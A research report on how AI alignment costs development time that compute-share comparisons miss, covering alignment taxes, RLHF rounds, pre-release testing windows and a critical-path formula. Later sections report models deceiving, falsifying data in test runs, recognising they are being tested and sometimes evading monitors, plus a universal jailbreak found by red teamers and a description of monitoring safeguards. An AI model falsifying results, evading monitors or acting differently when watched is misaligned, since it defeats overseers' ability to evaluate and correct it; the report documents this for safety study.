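# Development time as a cost of AI alignment that compute comparisons leave out

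## What does it mean for an alignment method to cost time?

An alignment method is a procedure for making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. It includes the training that shapes the system's behaviour and the checks that the developer runs before trusting the result. People who compare methods often express a method's cost as the computing power ("compute") it uses, as a share of a stated total such as the compute used in the first training run. A method can also cost time, because a developer may wait weeks or months between having a capable model and having one it is willing to release. In a race with other developers, that wait could matter more than the compute used.

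In 2023, Meta released three sizes of its Llama 2 language models but delayed a fourth "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team" (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Red teaming means having people attack a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The first stage of training for the delayed model, which has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), took about 1.04 million hours of graphics-processor time. Red teaming uses very little compute, since it mostly consists of people typing to the model and reading its answers.

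On a cluster of 2,000 processors, 1.04 million processor-hours is about 22 days, but Touvron and colleagues described the chat versions of Llama 2 as the result of several months of alignment research and repeated tuning. The comparison is rough, because some of those months went into working out the methods and may have overlapped with the first stage of training. Meta probably lost little by holding back the smaller model, since it released a stronger 70-billion-parameter model at the same time.

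### From a pretrained model to a released one

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection (2 trillion words and word fragments for Llama 2). The pretrained model continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape the model's behaviour. For Llama 2, it began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers.

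Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. In RLHF, people compare answers and mark the better one, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. RL then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. As the language model changes, its answers become less like the ones that people judged, so Touvron and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons while they improved the model.

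The cost of alignment is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, whether in developer time, compute or performance. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized it. Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, also given in the LessWrong entry, are to make developers and governments willing to accept it and to do research that lowers it.

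Readers can easily take "developer time" in such definitions to mean labour. Ten engineers working for one month and one engineer working for ten months use the same amount of labour, but the lone engineer finishes nine months later. Technical papers have often narrowed the term being defined even further, to lost performance alone. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), for instance, uses it for declines in ability under alignment training, such as lower scores on reasoning benchmarks.

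### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, divided the costs of alignment into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, in researchers' time, compute, and payment for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the "wall-clock time taken to produce a sufficiently aligned model from a pretrained model".

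Leike made the performance tax fairly exact by expressing it as compute. If the aligned model needs T% more compute when answering to match the unaligned model's performance on some task, the tax is T%. Generating two answers and keeping the better one doubles the compute, so the tax is 100%. Leike put the tax for generating four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40%. A commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* (2023), a LessWrong post with excerpts from his essay, pointed out that average compute would be 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original, so the tax is 30%.

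He could only guess at the development tax. He thought developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so the percentage should fall as models grow.

He gave no comparable exchange rate for time, but he did give a reason why delay costs money even for a company with no competitors. If customers would pay to use the unaligned model now, each day spent aligning it is a day of lost sales. At a million dollars of sales a day, a 30-day delay means $30 million in lost sales.

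That argument depends on its "if", and Leike's own evidence from 2022 counts against it. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. In human evaluations, even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on average. Few people wanted the raw model, so much of the time that OpenAI spent on post-training (about nine months for GPT-3, by Leike's account) was product development that a company with no interest in safety would also have needed. Strictly, the tax is the time needed to produce a sufficiently aligned model minus the time needed to produce one that a less careful company would be willing to sell. Leike's definition counts all of the first period, so it overstates the tax.

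The word "sufficiently" in the definition leaves the standard open, so a developer can cut its time-to-deployment tax to almost nothing by lowering the standard, without improving its methods. The definition also counts time only from a pretrained model onward, so it excludes months spent inventing the method beforehand or changing how pretraining works.

Leike also expected developers to use AI systems to do alignment research. He thought the performance tax would matter much less there, because such a system doesn't have to compete for customers and could be worth running even if it were ten times less efficient than an unaligned one. He thought time would still matter, because if alignment research falls behind the growth in AI capabilities, the remaining option is to slow down or pause AI progress, which he considered a very difficult coordination problem.

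### Two vocabularies from 2020

The distinction between time and other costs predates Leike's essay. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo described three ways a safe AI system might compete with others. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready sooner than competing systems, or not much later. Kokotajlo had made a rougher version of this distinction in a footnote to *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019). He imagined a dangerous period in which people can build powerful unsafe systems but nobody yet knows how to build a safe one, even though a safe one would cost about the same once somebody worked out how.

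He gave value learning, which trains the best existing AI systems to have human values, as an example of a cheap method that comes late. He rated it as very performance-competitive and pretty cost-competitive, but not very date-competitive, because he expected it to be harder to get right than other proposals. He called these ratings "hot takes", and they are based on his impression of the research rather than measurements.

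Suppose pretraining keeps a cluster busy for 100 days. A compute-heavy alignment method adds 10% to the processing, all of it ordinary training on the same cluster, so it takes ten more days. A feedback-heavy method adds only 1%, or one day of processing, but spreads it over four rounds. Before each round, people spend three weeks collecting and checking judgements of the latest model, which brings the total to 85 days. The feedback-heavy method therefore uses a tenth of the additional compute, but the model comes out 75 days later than it would with the compute-heavy method.

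In the same months, Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was working on a different division. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) judges each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether the training objective is one that people would want a system to pursue, and inner alignment is whether training really produces a system that pursues it. Performance competitiveness is how useful the finished system is. Training competitiveness, the criterion that bears on time, is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the procedure "without completely throwing away that lead".

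A lead is naturally measured in time (how long a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability), so the definition covers delay. Hubinger made the same point in the comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, where he described his training criterion as roughly Kokotajlo's cost and date criteria combined. He liked the combination because a researcher can then tell whether to improve the training process (if a proposal scores badly on training) or the objective (if it scores badly on performance).

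In practice, though, the combined criterion tends to obscure time. Hubinger's comments under it on the early proposals in his list are mostly about efficiency, including how many resources RL needs in complicated environments and how much a model learns from each example. He did acknowledge that a proposal could fail because its safety check was too hard to pass, which amounts to a delay. But his first proposal combines RL with tools for inspecting the model's internals, and if the inspection finds a problem, the developer discards the model and starts again. That could take months, yet Hubinger discussed it as a benefit under inner alignment and didn't mention it in his remarks on the proposal's training competitiveness.

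Kokotajlo replied that cost and date vary independently, or perhaps even tend slightly in opposite directions. Some schemes are already well specified but would need huge amounts of compute, while others are vague and would need a lot of tweaking and cautious testing but not much compute. Christiano, in the same discussion, preferred to combine cost and performance into a single figure, "competitive with X% overhead", but left date out of it. He wrote that whether his own favoured approach would be date-competitive depended on how fast people figured out how to do it. That seems right, and it means that a reader can't infer from a low overhead percentage when the method will be ready.

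Hubinger's merged criterion was reasonable for sorting research ideas in 2020, since nobody could have put dates on most of the proposals, but Kokotajlo's separate criterion is better for asking who wins a race. Kokotajlo later said he liked Leike's taxonomy somewhat more than his own. Leike's taxonomy has the advantage of defining when to start measuring time, but Kokotajlo's makes the better comparison. He pointed out that what matters is how long the safe scheme takes relative to the unsafe ones.

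### When delays add up

How far a developer falls behind its competitors depends on more than the time an alignment method adds. Suppose two developers each release a new model every six months, and one of them adds an alignment step that takes a month.

If the step delays only the release, and training of the next model goes ahead on schedule, the careful developer's models come out in months 7, 13 and 19 instead of 6, 12 and 18. Every release is one month late, but the gap doesn't grow, so this is a one-off lag. If the next model has to wait for the step to finish, the releases come out in months 7, 14 and 21, and the gap grows by a month each time. This is a slower cycle. For a delay of *d* months, a one-off lag leaves the developer *d* months behind after any number of releases, while a slower cycle leaves it *n* × *d* months behind after *n* releases. With a one-month delay, the developer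 is one month behind after six releases in the first case and six months behind, a whole generation of models, in the second. A developer with a three-month lead would stay ahead indefinitely with a one-off lag, but would use up its lead in three releases with a slower cycle.

A release delay postpones making a model public, while a research delay postpones the training or experiments that lead to the next model. In project planning, a serial step is a task that can't start until an earlier one has finished, and the critical path is the longest chain of such steps. No one can complete the project in less time than that chain takes. A research delay lengthens the critical path to the next model, but a release delay usually doesn't. Meta's hold on the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 was a release delay, and nothing in the paper suggests that work on later models stopped for it.

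Delaying a model's release can also delay its successor. The engineers who fix the unreleased model may be the same people who would otherwise be building the next one, and a late launch will set back the next training run if the company pays for that run out of sales.

### The claim and its main rival

This report tests the claim that, in a race between AI developers, the larger cost of alignment may be calendar time, and that comparisons by compute share leave most of it out. Yudkowsky quantified a strong version of this claim in *Aligning adds time* (2017). He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but keeps a better than 25% chance of success. He proposed that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Under this proposal, if cutting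 every corner takes two years, the careful project would normally take at least three. If cutting every corner takes six years, the careful project would normally take at least eight.

Some of Yudkowsky's reasons have nothing to do with computing power. Tests are longer and deeper, more people have to approve decisions, and the team stops to investigate surprises that a careless team would patch over. Where a human has to sign off on important events, the work can't go faster than that person. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* includes the argument that a safety-conscious group therefore needs to be on course for more than a year of lead time. But Yudkowsky supported the 50% figure mostly with analogies to projects such as space probes, secure operating systems and surgery. He was also writing about a system far more powerful than a chatbot, built by people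 who might get only one try.

The main rival view is that the time cost is small, or that developers can make up the lost time. Leike, who named the tax and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, holds this view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him arguing that developers can evolve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". In the same article, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. If that is true, much of Yudkowsky's extra time is unnecessary, because most of his precautions are for a project that must not fail even once. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike listed worrying behaviour in early models with heavy RL training, including high rates of deception in OpenAI's o1, but concluded that alignment increasingly looks solvable.

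Shortening development would mean replacing slow human work with compute. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents could carry out alignment post-training on failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is good evidence that AI can do some of the skilled work, but the number of days saved before a release depends on which steps still have to wait for people.

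The two views are closer on one point than they look, because safeguards that evolve with each model require new work for each model. For the added development time to stay small, that work has to get faster as models improve, or developers have to do it while they build the next model instead of beforehand.

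## Which steps take time that more computing power cannot buy back?

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike listed the steps of alignment training as of late 2022. A developer gathered prompts and demonstrations, fine-tuned the model on them, had people compare its answers, trained reward models on those comparisons, ran RL, and finally asked people to evaluate the result. He wrote that these steps are sequential and that each one typically needs some repetition and debugging. More processors can shorten some of the steps, but they help little with those that wait on people to read, write or decide.

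### What each step waits for

Prompts are the requests that the model practises on, and demonstrations are good answers that people write to them. Neither requires the new model, so a developer can collect both during pretraining. A fairly small number of demonstrations can also be enough. Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 for Llama 2 after finding that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as handwritten ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left out this kind of supervised stage and relied on human comparisons and reinforcement learning.

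Once the pretrained model and the demonstrations are ready, supervised fine-tuning is just computation (two passes over the examples for Llama 2). The same is true of training a reward model once the comparisons have been collected. More processors help with both. Reinforcement learning is less predictable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of RLHF, describes the training as unstable and highly sensitive to its settings. A developer with spare compute can try many settings at once, but somebody still has to work out why a run went wrong.

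Collecting comparisons is slower because people have to judge answers the model has already produced. For Llama 2, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one and graded how much better it was. Human evaluation at the end of the process involves the same kind of reading. Hiring more annotators produces more judgements per week, but the annotators can't start until the model is ready.

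This wait would be modest for a single round, but developers repeated the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and running RL several times. Touvron and colleagues gathered new comparisons from the latest chat model before each round of tuning to keep the reward model accurate. *RLHF Deciphered* calls this repetition effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

Three projects documented how often they collected human data. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week for about five weeks, collecting 22,000 comparisons. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons and new fine-tuning data. Llama 3's annotators also wrote harder prompts as the model improved, so some prompts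 could not be written until the previous round was finished.

Bai and colleagues collected an average of about 4,400 comparisons a week. Meta's Llama 2 team collected about 100,000, more than twenty times as many, yet it also worked in weekly batches and trained its versions one after another. Spending more made each batch larger, but the batches still had to be taken in order. The weekly schedule was probably convenient rather than the shortest possible, so these projects don't establish a minimum time per round.

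The rounds also delayed other work less than their total length suggests. Bai and colleagues did most of their experiments on earlier data while the weekly collection continued. For Llama 3, Meta branched a multilingual model off the main pretraining run and used it to collect annotations in other languages until pretraining finished. It made a similar branch for code. Annotation that overlaps with pretraining doesn't add to the time between the end of pretraining and release. These examples date from 2022 to 2024, and developers can now get many such judgements from AI models.

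By Leike's account, the whole pipeline took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but by late 2022 he thought the company could produce "a pretty good model within 3 months" because it had existing infrastructure and could reuse data and code. The saving of about six months therefore came mostly from work OpenAI had already done, and it would last only as long as the old data and code suited the new model.

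He immediately called this calculation flawed, because developers will eventually be unable to use the same techniques to align more capable models on tasks so hard that people struggle to judge the results. He wanted AI systems to help evaluate those results, but the infrastructure to do that well was still being developed. A developer that has to change its method may have to repeat some of the original nine months of work. Both figures are one insider's estimates, and "pretty good" may be a lower standard than OpenAI applied to GPT-3.

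### How long testing takes

Developers also have to test the trained model, and they often give outsiders early access to test it too. Some of the results appear in system cards, documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks.

The table shows how much time outside testers had with models from 2025 and 2026, where a developer or tester disclosed it. METR is a nonprofit that tests what models can do autonomously, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, SecureBio works on biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body. Most of the figures come from system cards and METR's reports, as collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 researched and a person spot-checked. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

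| Model | Launch | Tester | Length of testing | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week | METR report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | system card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | system card; METR report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR report |
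| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | system card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | system card |

These cases may not be typical, since many developers don't disclose how long their testers had. But all of these evaluations were shorter than 20 business days, the length appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

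According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers who have one to three weeks can use existing prompts and public benchmarks to find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model show its full ability, or rerun tests that failed. A longer window gives them time for this work, but it can delay the release, and the developer has to assign staff to oversee the testing.

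Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so in their comparison more time also means more hours of expert work. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a larger team could achieve in one week. I expect a larger team would make up part of the difference, because several people can attack a model at the same time. It would help less with designing an experiment, finding out that it doesn't work, and fixing it, because those steps happen in order.

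Apollo's experience with two models in 2026 supports this. It received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 12 days before launch, but declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. It had three days with GPT-6 Astra, including two with high-throughput access. In one simulated research task, it found falsified data in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs and in none of 20,000 control runs.

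Apollo had plenty of runs, but Astra often stated in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. It did this in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the limited window, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Another 30,000 runs of the same task would have made the percentages more precise without solving that problem. Apollo would probably have needed tests that the model was less likely to recognize, which take people time to devise.

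Repairs create another wait, because testers can't check a fix until it is finished. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak (a way round the safeguards that works across many requests) in GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert red teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI couldn't properly verify the final configuration.

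Developers can test for months without adding months to the schedule if they start before the model is finished. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how more than 100 outside red teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. According to the GPT-4o system card, testing began in early March 2024, about ten weeks before the May 13 launch, and continued into late June. Most of this testing overlapped with other work on the model. However, a model may change a lot during a long test, so the version that testers examined can differ from the one people use, a drawback that Charnock and colleagues also raise.

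A developer can also keep outside testing from delaying a release by leaving it until after launch. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testing after launch can still uncover problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. Findings from earlier tests had led to such changes.

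Internal checks take anywhere from a day to weeks. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as having "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, after weeks of testing, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it, and it restricts use for an initial period afterward. Anthropic put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview through a 24-hour alignment review before making it widely available inside the company on February 24, 2026. This was the first time Anthropic had delayed internal use for such a review.

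A hold on internal use can delay research, because staff can't use the model to help build the next one. A 24-hour hold is too short to cause much delay. But the same system card suggests that evaluation could depend more on people as models improve. Mythos Preview scored near the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to use less certain methods, including staff reports on the model's strengths and weaknesses. More compute makes an automated test run faster, but employees still need time to use a model before they can form an opinion of it.

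### A formula for the time that remains

These waits delay a release only if they are on the critical path, the longest sequence of steps that must be done in order. Suppose outside testers need four weeks with a finished model, and engineers need three weeks to build a filter for its outputs. If both groups start on the same day, the model is ready for release after four weeks. Shortening the tests by a week would bring the release forward by a week, but building the filter faster would not change the date.

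For the steps on the critical path, a simple formula separates the time that people need from the time that faster machines can reduce:

*T* = *H* + *A*/*k*

*T* is the length of the whole cycle. *H* is the human-paced time, which includes reading, designing tests and making decisions. *A* is the time that automatable work takes now, and *k* is the factor by which the developer speeds it up, either with more processors or with AI systems that do the engineering. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

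If a 12-week cycle has four weeks of human-paced time and eight weeks of automatable work, making the automatable work four times faster shortens the cycle to 4 + 8/4 = 6 weeks. The whole cycle is only twice as fast, and the human-paced share rises from one third to two thirds.

| Speed-up of automatable work (*k*) | Length of cycle | Human-paced share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 33% |
| 2 | 8 weeks | 50% |
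| 4 | 6 weeks | 67% |
| 8 | 5 weeks | 80% |
| no limit | approaches 4 weeks | approaches 100% |

More computing power can make this cycle at most three times as fast. Once *k* reaches 4, doubling it saves one week, whereas halving the human-paced time would save two. A developer that already has fast machines should therefore try harder to shorten its reviews, approvals and test design.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the division between *H* and *A* can change. Replacing human annotators with an AI judge moves work from *H* to *A*, and some work moves back to *H* when an old test stops being informative and experts have to invent another. The formula also assumes that no steps overlap, so it would overstate the length of the cycle for a project like Llama 3, where some annotation took place during pretraining.

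The outcome of a race depends on how long a careful developer takes compared with a less careful one. Suppose a competitor does the same automatable work but skips two of the four human-paced weeks. At the original speed, the careful developer takes 12 weeks and the competitor takes 10, so the careful cycle is 20% longer. When automatable work runs four times as fast (*k* = 4), they take six and four weeks, and the careful cycle is 50% longer. The gap is still two weeks, but the competitor now gets more done in that time.

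The opposite happens if machines can do the extra safety work. If the careful developer's extra two weeks are all automated tests, then at *k* = 4 the careful cycle takes 6 weeks instead of 5.5, or about 9% longer. How faster AI affects the time alignment adds therefore depends largely on whether the extra work has to move at human speed.

The formula describes one release. Over six releases, a month-long alignment step delays the developer by one month in total if the work overlaps with training the next model, and by six months if each new model has to wait for it to finish.

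Many real cases will fall in between. Suppose the step takes *d* months and holds up work on the next model for *s* of them. Release number *n* is then *d* + (*n* − 1) × *s* months late. With a one-month step that blocks the next model for half a month, the sixth release is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 months late. This could happen if engineers spend the first two weeks repairing the old model, then work on the new one for the remaining two while outsiders check the repairs.

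The same lag matters more when cycles are short. Six non-overlapping one-month steps add 24 weeks, at four weeks a month. That delay lengthens a series of six 12-week cycles by a third, from 72 weeks to 96, and a series of six 6-week cycles by two thirds, from 36 weeks to 60.

### Does a careful project need 50% more time?

In 2017, Yudkowsky estimated that developing an aligned AGI would take at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. That is much longer than most of the waits above. In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a version of the proposal with added comments, he addressed people who agreed that an intelligent system wouldn't automatically have good values but doubted that alignment would take significantly longer.

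Both projects in the comparison have the same ideas and similar computing resources, so the difference in development time has to come from how they work. The careful team has more to build, including tools for transparency and monitoring, and perhaps a separate AI, trained on different data, that inspects the main one. Some safety properties have to hold in every part of the system, so the team has to adapt each proposed optimization technique to those requirements and then examine it closely.

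The careful team also gives up shortcuts. It might avoid rented cloud servers because it doesn't trust the provider with its code. It can't use an enormous neural network for a component if people need to understand what that component does. It lets the AI improve itself only in small, relatively safe ways, so its programmers have to build abilities that the careless project would get from further self-improvement.

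Other delays come directly from people. Human sign-offs take time, as do pauses to investigate surprises. Before the AI acts, programmers also discuss with it at length what it expects to happen, and their colleagues slow it down to study its internal reasoning.

This list mixes *H* and *A* from the formula. Human review and long discussions belong to *H*. Building monitoring tools is engineering, and AI agents can now do much of that faster. OpenAI's internal monitoring of GPT-6 Astra resembles Yudkowsky's separate inspecting AI, but it runs automatically whenever the model is used with tools, and it alerts people who can stop a workload. Human review then delays only the cases the monitor flags, which is a much smaller delay than having people approve every major step. This depends on the monitor catching the cases that matter, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors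 when told to try.

Yudkowsky argues for so many precautions at once because engineers can rarely predict which part of a new system will come closest to failing. Nobody knew beforehand that the Space Shuttle's O-rings (the seals between sections of its booster rockets) would be the part that failed, so the engineers couldn't have strengthened only those. In his view, a team without a deep understanding of its AI has to overengineer all of it. This is a good reason to expect some extra time, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

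He based the percentage on what he took to be normal in other fields. He compared alignment to launching a space probe that nobody can correct afterwards, to NASA software with almost no bugs, to the secure operating system OpenBSD, to hospital equipment, to surgery on humans as opposed to large plants, and to nuclear power stations as opposed to coal ones. In an added comment, he wrote that a system with two or more such demands would be unusual if it didn't need at least 50% more development time.

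Several of these comparisons are about money rather than time. He said that the NASA code cost 100 times as much per line, that the hospital equipment carried a price premium, and that most of a rocket's cost comes from the requirement that it not explode. A project can cost 100 times as much and still finish on the same day if enough people can work on it in parallel. The OpenBSD and surgery comparisons are about time, but he introduced both estimates with "probably" and gave no measurements.

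The comparisons also come from other kinds of engineering. A space probe gets one launch, but a developer can test a language model, release it to a few users, and correct it. OpenAI and Anthropic both do a version of this when they restrict early internal use. The space probe is a better comparison for the far more powerful system Yudkowsky had in mind than for the next chatbot release.

For his other argument, he recalled an experiment in which students predicted nearly the same completion dates for a project in the best case and in an average case, then usually finished slightly later than their worst-case forecast. He suggested that people who think alignment will add little time may likewise be imagining that everything goes well. He is probably right, but optimism makes careless projects late too. His argument supports a 50% difference only if the unpleasant surprises fall mostly on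 the alignment work. They might, since that work is newer and developers have less practice at it, but Yudkowsky didn't show that they do.

Testing his figure would require comparing a careful and a careless project with the same ideas and resources, and nobody has observed such a pair. Rival companies differ in their staff, data and computing power, so the gap between their release dates doesn't measure their caution. Leike's nine months can't stand in for the careful project's time either, since they include product work that any company would have done.

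The disclosed testing times allow a rough check of Yudkowsky's figure against present practice. For a developer that would otherwise release a model every six months, 50% more time means three more months. The longest outside evaluation in the table lasted three weeks, which would add about 12% to a six-month cycle even if all other work stopped for it. The EU's 20 business days would add about 15%. Outside testing alone therefore adds much less than 50%, and internal work would have to account for the rest.

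These windows show how long developers were willing to wait, but his claim was about how long a project needs to have a reasonable chance of success. After three days with Astra, Apollo didn't think it had learned enough to judge the model's alignment. A developer could narrow the question by recording, for each release, the days when only an alignment step remained. That would measure the delay at the developer's chosen standard of care, and outside testers could then say how much longer they would have needed.

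## Do comparisons by share of compute understate the cost?

A compute share is the computing power a developer uses for alignment divided by some larger total. The best-known early figures are for InstructGPT and come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations a second. The share is (4.9 + 60) / 3,640, or about 1.8%, and Ouyang and colleagues called the cost of better alignment "modest relative to pretraining".

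*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) later estimated the compute used for the same work. Its figure for supervised fine-tuning, about 0.1% of pretraining compute, agrees with OpenAI's, but its figure for training on human comparisons, about 0.2%, is roughly an eighth of what OpenAI reported. One possible reason is that OpenAI mixed pretraining data into its RL to keep the model from losing ability on standard benchmarks. An estimate based on the number of practice answers could leave out the compute used on that data.

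In the 2023 estimate, people's preference for a small InstructGPT over the largest GPT-3 was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute more than 130-fold. This figure follows from the models' relative sizes, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 models of every size on the same amount of text, so compute rose in proportion to size. It applies only to what people preferred, since standard language benchmarks showed little or no improvement. Still, using 1.8% more compute for a benefit equivalent to a 130-fold increase makes the resources needed for alignment look negligible.

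Leike's guess that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 is roughly three to eleven times the 1.8% figure for compute alone. The two figures are compatible because Leike's also includes labour and software. Compute was therefore a small part of what alignment cost OpenAI, even without counting the cost of the months it took.

### Post-training since 2024

Those figures are now out of date, though the compute share stayed tiny for a while. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 5,000 of the 2.788 million processor-hours for its V3 model on post-training, or less than 0.2%, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same pretrained base, reinforcement learning took 147,000 processor-hours, or about 5% of the pretraining figure, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

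Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, reported in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training, and by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, so Epoch AI didn't expect the growth to last much longer than a year.

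Some developers now spend most of their compute after pretraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that additional training and RL made up 85% of the model's compute, more than five times what went into the base model.

Nearly all of this growth could be for something other than alignment. DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a solution is correct, and Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on long coding tasks. In 2022, post-training compute was a reasonable stand-in for alignment compute, because most post-training taught the model to follow instructions. A developer that now uses half its compute for post-training could be using 1% of the total for alignment or 20%, and none of these disclosures separates alignment from other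 post-training.

Even an exact share of compute wouldn't show how long the work took. Lambert's textbook describes an RL run for Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter open model, that took four weeks on 200 processors, or about 134,000 processor-hours. R1's RL used slightly more, 147,000 processor-hours. On a cluster of 2,048 processors, the size DeepSeek used to train V3, it would have taken three days if the work had divided evenly, about a ninth as long as the Olmo run.

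### A share of what?

Alignment's percentage of compute also depends on the total it is measured against. Most people compare alignment with the final training run, which produces the released model, but developers spend much more on the experiments leading up to it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

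Suppose a final run uses 1,000 units of compute and alignment takes 18 of them, or 1.8%. If final runs are 9.6% of all research compute, research uses about 10,400 units in total, and the 18 units are 0.17% of that. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). With that split, the 18 units are less than 0.1% of the company's total compute.

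Someone making a careless comparison could use any of these three percentages for the same work. The two smaller ones are also unfair, because their totals include pretraining experiments while the 18 units leave out alignment experiments. If alignment researchers run ten units of experiments for every unit in the final run, as other researchers apparently do, the share of research compute goes back up to about 1.8%. Denain and Wu add that their figures measure spending. The same spending buys fewer calculations in experiments than in final runs, because experiments keep processors less busy.

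*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes a safeguard that runs whenever certain models do. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varied substantially between workloads. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and it is a large part of RL because a model has to make attempts before they can be scored.

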